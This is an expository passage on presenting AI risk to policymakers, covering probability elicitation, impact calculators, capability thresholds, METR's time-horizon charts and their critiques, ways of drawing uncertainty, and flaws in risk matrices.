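In health research, Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that adding the chance of another event, such as a car accident, doesn't change how likely a disease seems. This is compatible with the extinction finding because participants in the health studies already had the probability of the disease and only had to judge its size. People asked about extinction had to come up with a number themselves, with much less to go on.

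An official who reads that the public puts the risk of extinction at some percentage should therefore find out whether the question included examples, and shouldn't compare the figure with one from a survey that asked differently. Expert estimates may have the same problem. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that both numbers could be too high or too low.

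He still thinks the figures are worth publishing so that people can compare their own views with them. People in a policy debate seldom state the probability they are starting from, and a published figure lets them say whether they are more or less worried than the experts, and why. That seems right, but the figures can help people argue in this way without being accurate.

### Impact calculators and side-by-side comparisons

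In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) tested 191 US federal officials from 22 agencies, most of them in senior grades. Each official read descriptions of six invented government programmes and chose the highest cost at which each programme would be worth funding.

The descriptions stated how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only an earlier step towards it. Toma and Bell varied these details and combined them into one measure of impact. Suppose a programme reaches 1 million people and gets an extra 10% of them to click on an advertisement for a health group, and one in 100 of those people then joins the group for a year:

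1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1 year = 1,000 person-years of impact

Officials paid only about twice as much for ten times the impact. They would have paid ten times as much if they cared only about impact and valued every person-year equally. Toma and Bell express the relationship between impact and value as an elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in value for each 1% rise in impact.

Toma and Bell then tried two aids. One was a calculator that showed the yearly cost per person helped beside each possible price, using only information the officials already had. The other put two versions of the same programme side by side, one with more impact. They also ran the experiment on 500 members of the US public.

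| Readers | Aid | Elasticity | Extra value placed on ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | None | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| Officials | Calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Officials | Side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times |
| Public | None | 0.21 | 1.6 times |
| Public | Either aid | 0.42 | 2.6 times |

This is some of the best evidence that reference points help decision-makers. The calculator gave officials no new facts, so their earlier answers can't have reflected their preferences alone. At least some had trouble doing the sums or knowing how to use the result. Officials who felt more certain of their answers also responded more to impact.

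One reason for caution is that only 13% of the officials invited took part, and they were spending imaginary money. An elasticity of 1 isn't obviously correct either, since a sensible official might value a programme for reasons other than the number of people it helps. The officials may also have inferred from the aids which answer the researchers wanted, because most people who see two programmes on the same screen that differ only in impact will guess that impact is supposed to matter.

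An AI report could also use both aids. Suppose one safeguard costs £12 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the hospital attack from 3% to 1%, while another costs £8 million and cuts it from 3% to 2%.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | £12 million | £8 million |
| Risk with the safeguard | 1% | 2% |
| Reduction in risk | 2 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
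| Cost per percentage point | £6 million | £8 million |

Safeguard B is cheaper, but safeguard A gives more protection per pound. A minister could work this out from two separate paragraphs, though Toma and Bell's results suggest that many wouldn't. The minister would still need the cost-loss rule to decide whether either safeguard was worth buying.

### How a comparison can steer the reader

The choice of comparison strongly affects how readers react to a figure. The summary of the Reactor Safety Study put the danger from nuclear reactors near that from meteorites, which made it look negligible. An author could likewise make a 1% chance of extinction from AI this century look enormous by comparing it with the chance of a large asteroid impact, or unremarkable by comparing it with some estimates for nuclear war.

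*Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1989 book *Improving Risk Communication*, argues that accepting one risk doesn't oblige people to accept a smaller one. It responds to the common argument that anyone who accepts driving, which kills about 240 people per million each year, ought to accept a new hazard that kills 10 per million. The chapter points out that fire in the home kills about a tenth as many people as driving does, and a homeowner should still take reasonable precautions against it.

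The reply works because the size of a risk is only one consideration in deciding whether to accept it. People also consider what they get in return, who bears the harm, whether they had a choice, and how much it would cost to reduce the danger. Drivers get somewhere by driving, but when an AI-assisted attack closes a hospital, its patients get nothing in return and never agreed to the risk.

People also react more strongly to hazards that are new, hard to observe, potentially catastrophic or outside their control. Many AI risks are all of these, so readers may see a comparison with car crashes as an attempt to dismiss their concerns. The National Academies recommend comparing the same hazard at different dates, or different ways of achieving the same purpose. For AI, this suggests comparing the current estimate with last year's, the risk without AI and the risk under each proposed safeguard,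 rather than with the risk from lightning or meteorites.

Someone who has no feel for "2 in a million" may still learn something from a familiar risk of about that size, even one of a different kind. The chapter suggests using several comparisons instead of one, partly because people may badly misjudge even a familiar risk. It also shows a poor example, a ladder of risks that runs from smoking down to being hit by lightning or a tornado. The ladder omits the uncertainty and the period of exposure, and doesn't specify whether each figure covers the whole population or only the people exposed.

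Telling people the average risk alongside their own can also affect how they see theirs, though less predictably. Ancker and colleagues found 15 results on this, and they conflict. In some of the more credible studies, people who learned that they were above average saw their own risk as higher. A company's board might react the same way to being above the industry average, even if the whole industry's risk was tiny. It might also relax on learning that the company was below average in an industry where every company's risk was high.

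### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a reference point that triggers safeguards when a model reaches it. The developer chooses these safeguards in advance, which avoids an argument about them when the model is ready for release and delay is expensive.

OpenAI has two such levels for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. It reaches Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at High, and during development as well for one at Critical.

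Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help with novel weapons that could do much more damage.

A regulator who learns that a model has reached High knows roughly what it can do and what the company has promised to do about it, but not how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do or how well the safeguards work. Murray and colleagues' objection that thresholds measure ability and not risk applies to all four levels. Hearing that a model hasn't reached CB-2 is only modestly reassuring, because the model could still greatly help someone make a known weapon.

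A board member could easily take the label "High" to mean that the risk is high after the safeguards, when it describes what the model can do without them. In one study that Ancker and colleagues rate as credible, adding labels such as "normal" or "positive" to medical test results made people react more strongly. "CB-1" is less alarming than "Critical", but it means nothing to a newcomer, so both companies' reports need a sentence of explanation each time they use the terms.

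Companies sometimes apply safeguards because they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. This is a sensible precaution, but the phrase can describe very different test results. Suppose the threshold is breaking into a test network in at least 10% of attempts, and a company tests two models 20 times each.

- **Model A** never succeeds. If its true success rate were 10%, it would still fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, so the company can't confidently rule out that it has crossed the threshold.
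- **Model B** succeeds four times, a rate of 20%. It has probably crossed the threshold, but a model with a true rate just below 10% would do at least that well up to 13% of the time, so the company can't be certain.

The company could truthfully say "cannot rule out" about both models. For model A, nine more failures in a row would have brought the chance of such a run below 5%, a common standard for ruling something out. The company may have had little reason to run those nine tests, since it had already decided to apply the safeguards. An official following the trend would see the same words for both models and miss a large increase in ability.

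The phrase can also mean that the model got full marks on every test, so none was hard enough to show the limit of its ability. In that case the company would need harder tests, because more attempts at the same ones wouldn't help. A report could make this clear by giving the number of attempts and successes, the level that would count as crossing the threshold, and the test that would settle the question.

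Even a well-reported threshold triggers action only by the developer. A health minister could add a public response, for example by requiring hospitals to test their backup systems within three months of any developer reporting a model at High or its equivalent. The ministry would have to check from time to time that developers hadn't redefined the level.

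## Charts that show a trend over time

Comparing this year's figure with last year's shows whether something has changed, but readers need a longer series to see whether the change is speeding up. Reports usually present that series as a chart. A well-known example in AI is METR's chart of time horizons, which AI researchers and Wall Street investors study for signs that the AI boom is accelerating or tapering off, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a 2026 New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

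The chart is also easy to misread. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called it the most misunderstood graph in AI. METR described the article as "particularly nuanced" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

### How METR makes a point on the chart

Each point on the chart is one AI model. Its horizontal position is the model's release date, and its vertical position is the model's time horizon, usually at a 50% success rate.

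METR starts with over a hundred tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR web page that hosts the chart, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

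An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results to predict how often the agent succeeds at tasks of a given length. The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × log₂(H ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. An invented model with a time horizon of two hours and an s of 0.6 would have these chances:

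| Time a human needs | Predicted chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

METR also publishes the 80% time horizon, which it reads from the same curve. For the invented model, it is about 24 minutes. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, H and s, so the two horizons aren't independent measurements. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon, even if it is no worse at the short tasks.

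The chart in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) has a logarithmic vertical axis, so each step up multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. The time horizon is about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, and the two gaps look almost equal because each is a rise of eight to ten times. A straight line on this axis means that time horizons double at a steady pace. The paper behind the chart, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. More recent estimates put the doubling time at around four months.

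### What the interval covers

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly drew random samples of its tasks and recalculated the horizon for each sample. The interval contains the middle 95% of those results, so it shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the set.

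In January 2026 METR published a note by one of the original paper's main authors, who had seen many people overstate the precision of the results. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true value for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Intervals used to extend about a factor of two in each direction, but they have widened as models complete more of the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do to find the model's upper limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones.

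Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because both attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy set would make both look more capable. Even so, according to the note, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Common misreadings

The vertical axis of a time-horizon chart shows how long tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. Some readers instead think the time horizon is how long an AI can work on its own. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, says that AI has been doubling "the amount of time it can stay on task".

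A doubling of the time horizon doesn't mean that AI can take over twice as much work, or that it is "getting twice as good", the phrase used in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. To find out how much faster people work with AI, researchers would have to record how long those people spend writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them.

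Managers also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the time horizon. The invented model above fails more than a third of one-hour tasks. METR's note points out that some tasks aren't worth automating until the success rate is at least 98%, particularly where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. The chart can't show the time horizon for that level of reliability. Measuring it at 99% would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, and the original set had only about 170 in total. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% time horizon would come out as zero.

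A model with a 50% success rate may always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company considering the model for a particular job would therefore learn more by testing it on that job than from the chart.

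Many people apply the chart to work in general. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complains that people on social media made this claim, though he accepts that the paper never did. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth in time horizons for other kinds of tasks, but very different levels. Time horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

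Even within software, METR compared AI with people who didn't know the project in advance, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same code for years would often be much quicker. The task also has to be a single piece of work, so an AI doesn't reach a time horizon of 1,000 hours by solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems.

Finally, the highest point on the chart may not be the most capable AI model available, because METR doesn't test every model and a result can appear long after the model's release. In May 2026, METR still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

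### Whether the slope is reliable

METR's note puts more weight on the slope of the line than on the exact value for any model, partly for a mathematical reason. If METR's figures for how long tasks take humans were all five times too long, every time horizon would be five times too high. On a logarithmic axis, this would move the whole line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same.

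Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the problems are too serious for this defence to work. METR recruited most of its human testers through its staff's professional contacts and had roughly three successful attempts per task. It paid testers by the hour, so people who took longer earned more, and only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed. Someone who finished early could presumably start another task, so hourly pay may not have slowed people down much. METR also found that its own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its recruits on problems in METR's code. About a third of the task groups Witkin could check had published solutions, which the models may have memorised.

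Witkin's most important argument is that errors in the human times may be larger for long tasks than for short ones, which would change the slope of the trend. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. METR's revised estimate for Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, was 320 minutes. That is 6.3 doublings, or one about every five months. If the human times are right for short tasks but five times too long for long ones, the time horizon of Opus 4.5 falls to 64 minutes. That is four doublings, or one every eight months.

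METR hadn't commented when Transformer published Witkin's article, but its own documents answer some of his points and concede others. According to the note, the results barely changed when METR added random errors to the human times. The note argues that even errors linked to task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000. But it also includes a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. As of its January 2026 update, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

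*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less stable. Their intervals widened by 14%, and counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's testers were consistently slow or fast by about as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

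This blog post isn't peer-reviewed, but its code is public and its results make random error an unlikely explanation for the trend. The results don't fully answer Witkin, because the analysis couldn't test what would happen if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data. The evidence that time horizons have been growing exponentially is therefore good, but the evidence that they now double every four months instead of every seven is weaker because it depends more on the long tasks.

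A reliable slope for these tasks could still be a poor guide to other work. In the original paper, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which Witkin considers the more realistic half. METR tried to cover more of this work in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Progress on tasks a computer can check remained exponential.

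Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with figures from inside AI companies. He finds that models doing real work succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% time horizon of four hours. Part of this gap is to be expected, because the companies' researchers know their own projects and METR's testers didn't. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. But his comparison is still a good reason to put "software tasks with automatic scoring" in the chart's title, where a minister will see it.

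### Linear and logarithmic axes

The choice of axis changes how both the trend and the uncertainty look. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, such as an extra hour. METR's revised estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 had an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The table shows where these values would appear on a chart 15 cm tall with 16 hours at the top.

| | Height on a linear axis starting at 0 | Height on a logarithmic axis starting at 1 second |
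|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (4 minutes) | under 0.1 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Bottom of the interval (170 minutes) | 2.7 cm | 12.6 cm |
| Estimate for Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | 5.0 cm | 13.5 cm |
| Top of the interval (729 minutes) | 11.4 cm | 14.6 cm |
| Length of the interval | 8.7 cm | 2.0 cm |

The interval fills more than half of the linear chart but only about an eighth of the logarithmic one. A reader used to linear axes could conclude from the logarithmic chart that METR knows the value quite precisely. But the linear chart compresses every model up to GPT-4 into the bottom millimetre, so AI appears to have made no progress for years and then improved suddenly.

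In 2020, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed US residents graphs of COVID-19 deaths with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, about 84% of people who saw the linear graph answered correctly, compared with about 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. People with the logarithmic graph also made worse predictions, and the two groups differed in how worried they were and which policies they preferred.

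The effect on policy preferences may not generalize. When Semra Sevi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Canada that year, the type of axis made no difference to people's support for confinement measures. This is consistent with the finding on comprehension, because people can misread a graph without changing their minds about a lockdown. By then, most participants had probably heard about the pandemic from many other sources. Fewer officials have a settled view of AI progress, so a chart might influence them more.

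Romano's question also suited the linear graph, since it was about the number of deaths and a logarithmic axis is designed to show the rate of growth. Someone who wants to know whether AI progress is accelerating needs the logarithmic graph, where acceleration appears as a bend in the line. On a linear graph, steady doubling and accelerating growth both curve steeply upwards.

An AI report can reasonably use a logarithmic axis if it helps readers with the parts they are likely to misread. The axis should have familiar labels, such as 1 minute, 1 hour and 1 day, and a note that each step multiplies the time. The uncertainty interval for the latest model should appear in numbers beside the point, for example "about 5 hours, but possibly 3 or 12". A small linear chart of the past two years would show how large the recent changes are.

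### Ways of drawing uncertainty

METR's interval appears as an error bar, a line through the point from the bottom of the range to the top. For a forecast, authors often use a fan, a set of shaded bands that widen into the future. A plume shows the results of many model runs over time, as separate lines or as one shaded area. A chart can also show a few sample outcomes, each a complete path that the future might take.

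*Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 reviews of research on risk communication, 12 of them focused on health. It found support for bar charts and for icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols with the affected people in a different colour. But researchers had not widely reviewed plumes or box plots (boxes that show the middle half of the values, with lines for the rest), although climate scientists commonly use both. This lack of research is a problem for AI reports too, because icon arrays suit a single probability and can't easily show a trend.

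In a classic 1987 experiment, Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan tested nine ways of showing an uncertain quantity. No chart was best for everything. People did well when the answer was marked on the chart and badly when they had to work it out. For example, many people shown a curve of how likely each value was took its highest point for the average, which is wrong for a lopsided curve. Time horizons have lopsided intervals, so an author who wants readers to know the central estimate should mark it on the chart and print the number.

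Error bars are compact, but they don't show which values inside the range are more likely, and they are poor for comparing two uncertain quantities. In 2015 Jessica Hullman and colleagues tested an animation that showed one possible outcome after another. Its viewers were more accurate than people who saw error bars at judging how often one quantity would be larger than another. A reader could use such an animation to judge how likely it is that one AI model really has a longer time horizon than another. The animation wouldn't work in a printed briefing, but a row of five or six small charts, each showing one possible outcome, might do a similar job.

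When a shaded area widens to show growing uncertainty, people can think that the thing being forecast is growing. The cone in US hurricane forecasts widens along the storm's expected path because forecasters are less sure where the storm will be in three days than tomorrow. Ian Ruginski and colleagues found in 2016 that people who saw the cone tended to think the storm itself would get bigger. People who saw a set of possible paths were less likely to make this mistake. Readers of a fan chart of AI risk could similarly take the widening fan for a growing danger. One of the reviews in Craig and colleagues' study found that people made a related error with forecast periods, thinking the risk was greatest at the end.

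Sample paths can also mislead readers, who may pay too much attention to one dramatic line or think the lines shown are the only possibilities. For most AI reports, a sensible choice would be error bars on past measurements and a few possible paths for the future, with a sentence explaining each. The author should check that readers understand the chart, since Craig and colleagues cite research in which people preferred formats that didn't help them understand climate projections.

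### The Bank of England's fan chart

The Bank of England began publishing fan charts of inflation in 1996 to draw attention to the whole range of possible outcomes rather than only a central forecast, which would almost certainly be slightly wrong. The darkest band covered the most likely outcomes, with paler bands on each side, and the fan could be lopsided if the Bank thought high inflation was a greater risk than low inflation. The Bank explained that if the same economic circumstances arose 100 times, it would expect inflation to fall inside the fan about 90 times.

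The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after it and other forecasters failed to foresee how far prices would rise following the pandemic. In April 2024 he recommended that the Bank drop its fan charts, which he thought had weak conceptual foundations, received little public attention and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't explain more directly. He advised it to publish alternative scenarios with its central forecast, such as one in which energy prices rise sharply. The Bank has since included such scenarios in its reports.

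For decision-makers, a scenario has an advantage over a fan chart, which can show that inflation might reach 5% but not what would cause this or how the Bank would respond. A fan chart of forecast AI ability has the same limitation. A minister might do more with a scenario in which AI agents can complete month-long hacking projects by 2028, because officials could work out which defences would fail.

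Fan charts are better than scenarios for readers who want to check a forecaster's record. About one outcome in ten should fall outside a 90% fan, so if four in ten do, the forecaster has been overconfident. Readers need many years of forecasts to check this, because forecasts made a few months apart tend to be wrong together. They can't check scenarios without probabilities this way, such as the OECD's four scenarios for AI in 2030. An AI report could avoid choosing between the two by describing two or three scenarios and giving the 90% interval in a table.

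### Showing where the data end

People are tempted to extend the straight line on METR's chart. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that projecting it forward appears to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2028. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), projected that if the trend of the previous six years continued for another two to four years, AI agents would be able to do many tasks that take people a week.

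So far, that projection looks slightly cautious, at least for software. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, some 20 months after METR's announcement. This doesn't show how long the trend will continue. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it sees no sign that growth is slowing, but the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Small differences in the data could therefore lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

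The result of a projection depends on both the starting value and the slope:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting value)

Suppose an official wants to know when AI models will reach a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of human work. The table starts from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and uses METR's revised estimate and both ends of its interval.

| Starting time horizon | Months needed if it doubles every 4 months | Months needed if it doubles every 7 months |
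|---|---|---|
| 729 minutes | 15 | 26 |
| 320 minutes | 20 | 35 |
| 170 minutes | 24 | 41 |

The answers run from early 2027 to the spring of 2029. A single line through the middle would hide this range, and the table doesn't account for growth speeding up or slowing down. METR's note mentions a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which one assumption about the speed-up, on which there is very little data, can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

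The vertical axis also becomes harder to interpret at longer time horizons. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no ongoing feedback, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. The note therefore leaves open whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

An author who extends a trend line should make it obvious which part is measured. The line can be solid up to the last measurement and dashed after it, with the date written where it changes. The dashed part needs a label stating the assumption, such as "if time horizons keep doubling every 4 to 7 months". Two dashed lines, one for doubling every 4 months and one for every 7, would be better than one. Colour alone isn't enough, because officials may print the report in black and white.

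The measurements also have an upper limit, which authors are more likely to forget. By May 2026 METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. On a chart from that period, a dot at 40 hours would have looked as reliable as the dot for GPT-4. The chart could instead have shaded everything above 16 hours and shown any model that exceeded the limit as an upward arrow marked "at least 16 hours".

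## Charts that rank risks against each other

To decide which risks to deal with first, governments and boards usually use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Risks in the corner where both are highest get the most attention.

Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which covers emergencies in an English county, is a typical example. It has five columns for likelihood, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and five rows for impact, from very low to very high. Officials place each risk by choosing one band on each axis. A flood with a 3% chance and a high impact, for example, goes in the third column and the second row from the top. The matrix fits more than 50 numbered risks on one page, with a key that sorts them into low, moderate, severe and critical.

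Boards like matrices because they are quick to read. The *Corporate Risk Register* (2026) of Ireland's public spending auditor, the Office of the Comptroller and Auditor General, shows how many of the office's own risks fall in each cell and how that number has changed since the previous quarter. A board member can see in seconds that three risks are more likely than not to cause very significant damage, up from two the previous quarter. Pickering writes in *Risk matrices* that organisations also use matrices to justify proposals and to show that a safeguard has reduced a risk.

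### How a matrix can get the order wrong

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, and gave mathematical reasons why they might not. His argument is easiest to follow on a matrix with four cells. Both axes run from 0 to 1, where an impact of 1 is the worst possible, and are each split at 0.5. The cell where both values are high is red, the cell where both are low is green, and the other two are yellow.

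A risk with a likelihood of 0.51 and an impact of 0.51 is red. Its expected loss, the likelihood multiplied by the impact, is 0.26. A risk with a likelihood of 0.49 and an impact of 1 is only yellow, but its expected loss is 0.49, nearly twice as large. A board that deals with red risks first would therefore start with the one that has the smaller expected loss. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of Cox's in which a matrix from a US military standard misranks two leakage hazards in the same way.

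More rows and columns would make such errors smaller but wouldn't remove them. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains a more modest standard called weak consistency, which requires every red risk to have a larger expected loss than every green one. The four-cell matrix meets it, since red risks are above 0.25 and green ones below. But yellow risks can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so nobody can safely use colour to rank them against red or green ones. If risks were spread evenly over the grid, only one pair in eight would consist of a red and a green. Cox says typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs.

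The errors are worst when the more harmful risks are also the less likely ones. The four risks below follow this pattern.

| Likelihood | Impact | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Green | 0.141 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Green | 0.135 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Yellow | 0.090 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Yellow | 0.035 |

Both yellow risks have a smaller expected loss than both green ones, so a board would do better to choose at random than to follow the colours. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Few real sets of risks are this unfavourable to a matrix, but AI risks tend towards the same pattern, because minor scams are common and a catastrophe is presumably much less likely.

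Another flaw is range compression, where very different risks share a cell. In Staffordshire's matrix, a 26% chance and a 95% chance both fall in the right-hand column, while 1 in 600 and 1 in a million both fall in the left-hand one. Raters make this worse if they avoid the ends of a scale, a habit that JPT, an oil industry journal, calls centering bias and lists among the known flaws of matrices. If nobody uses the outer bands, only nine cells of a 25-cell matrix are in use.

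A government may have good reasons to give a rare disaster more weight than its average losses would justify. It would then have to decide how much more, but a coloured grid already includes a weight without showing what it is.

### Axes whose steps multiply

The likelihood bands in Staffordshire's matrix start at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, each five times the one before. This lets one page show both rare and common risks, but a reader who sees columns numbered 1 to 5 may think the steps are equal. Logarithmic axes on trend charts cause similar misreadings.

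Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments to find out which designs help. They showed invented flood risks to people in the UK, recruited to match the population by age and sex. Some questions only required participants to read a value from the chart. Another 18 asked them to compare risks, for example by saying which of two flood defences had reduced the likelihood of flooding more.

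In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw one of four versions: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. Average scores on the 18 comparison questions were 7.6 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for square cells, 7.8 for growing cells and 7.2 for the text. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small. Most participants could read a matrix, as average scores on the simple questions were between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8, but on average they got fewer than half of the comparisons right.

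The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Half saw each axis numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The explanation of each level was either in a separate key or beside the level. The table shows average scores out of 18.

| Labels and key | Standard matrix | Matrix with growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
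| 1 to 5, explained on the axes or in the text | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625, explained on the axes or in the text | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels made by far the biggest difference, raising the average from 7.6 to 10.4. Suppose one flood defence moves a risk from the highest likelihood level to the second-highest, and another moves a different risk from the second-lowest level to the lowest. Both are drops of one on the ordinary scale, but on the new scale they are drops of 500 and 4, so it is obvious which reduction is larger. Everyone had already read that each step meant a fivefold increase, so the labels gave them no new information.

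The new labels made it much easier to answer questions about how many times likelier one risk was than another, because participants could work from numbers printed on the axis. Sutherland and colleagues still found a clear improvement after removing those questions. The labels also helped people who had used risk matrices before, which matters for officials. The growing cells showed no statistically significant advantage over the standard ones in either experiment.

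These results support the new labels more than the matrix. Both text versions with the new labels outperformed every matrix with the old ones. However, each chart showed only one or two risks, and a paragraph describing 50 would be far harder to use. The researchers also acknowledge that the new labels can make a rough judgement look precise by giving it a score such as 625.

Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that people preferred reductions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that those who were best with numbers showed this bias most. On Staffordshire's scale, for example, cutting a risk from 24% to 6% leaves it in the same column, while cutting it from 6% to 4% moves it to a lower one. A board that wanted to see a colour change might pay for the smaller reduction. The leaflet gives no figures for the bias, and the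 study behind it was still under review, but its advice to avoid colour when the aim is to inform is easy to follow.

### The UK National Risk Register

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified government assessment. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out in July and contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate its likelihood using the same five bands as Staffordshire.

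For impact, they score seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services, and combine the scores. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these bands for two of the measures:

| Impact score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1–8 | 9–40 | 41–200 | 201–1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Economic cost | £ millions | £ tens of millions | £ hundreds of millions | £ billions | £ tens of billions |

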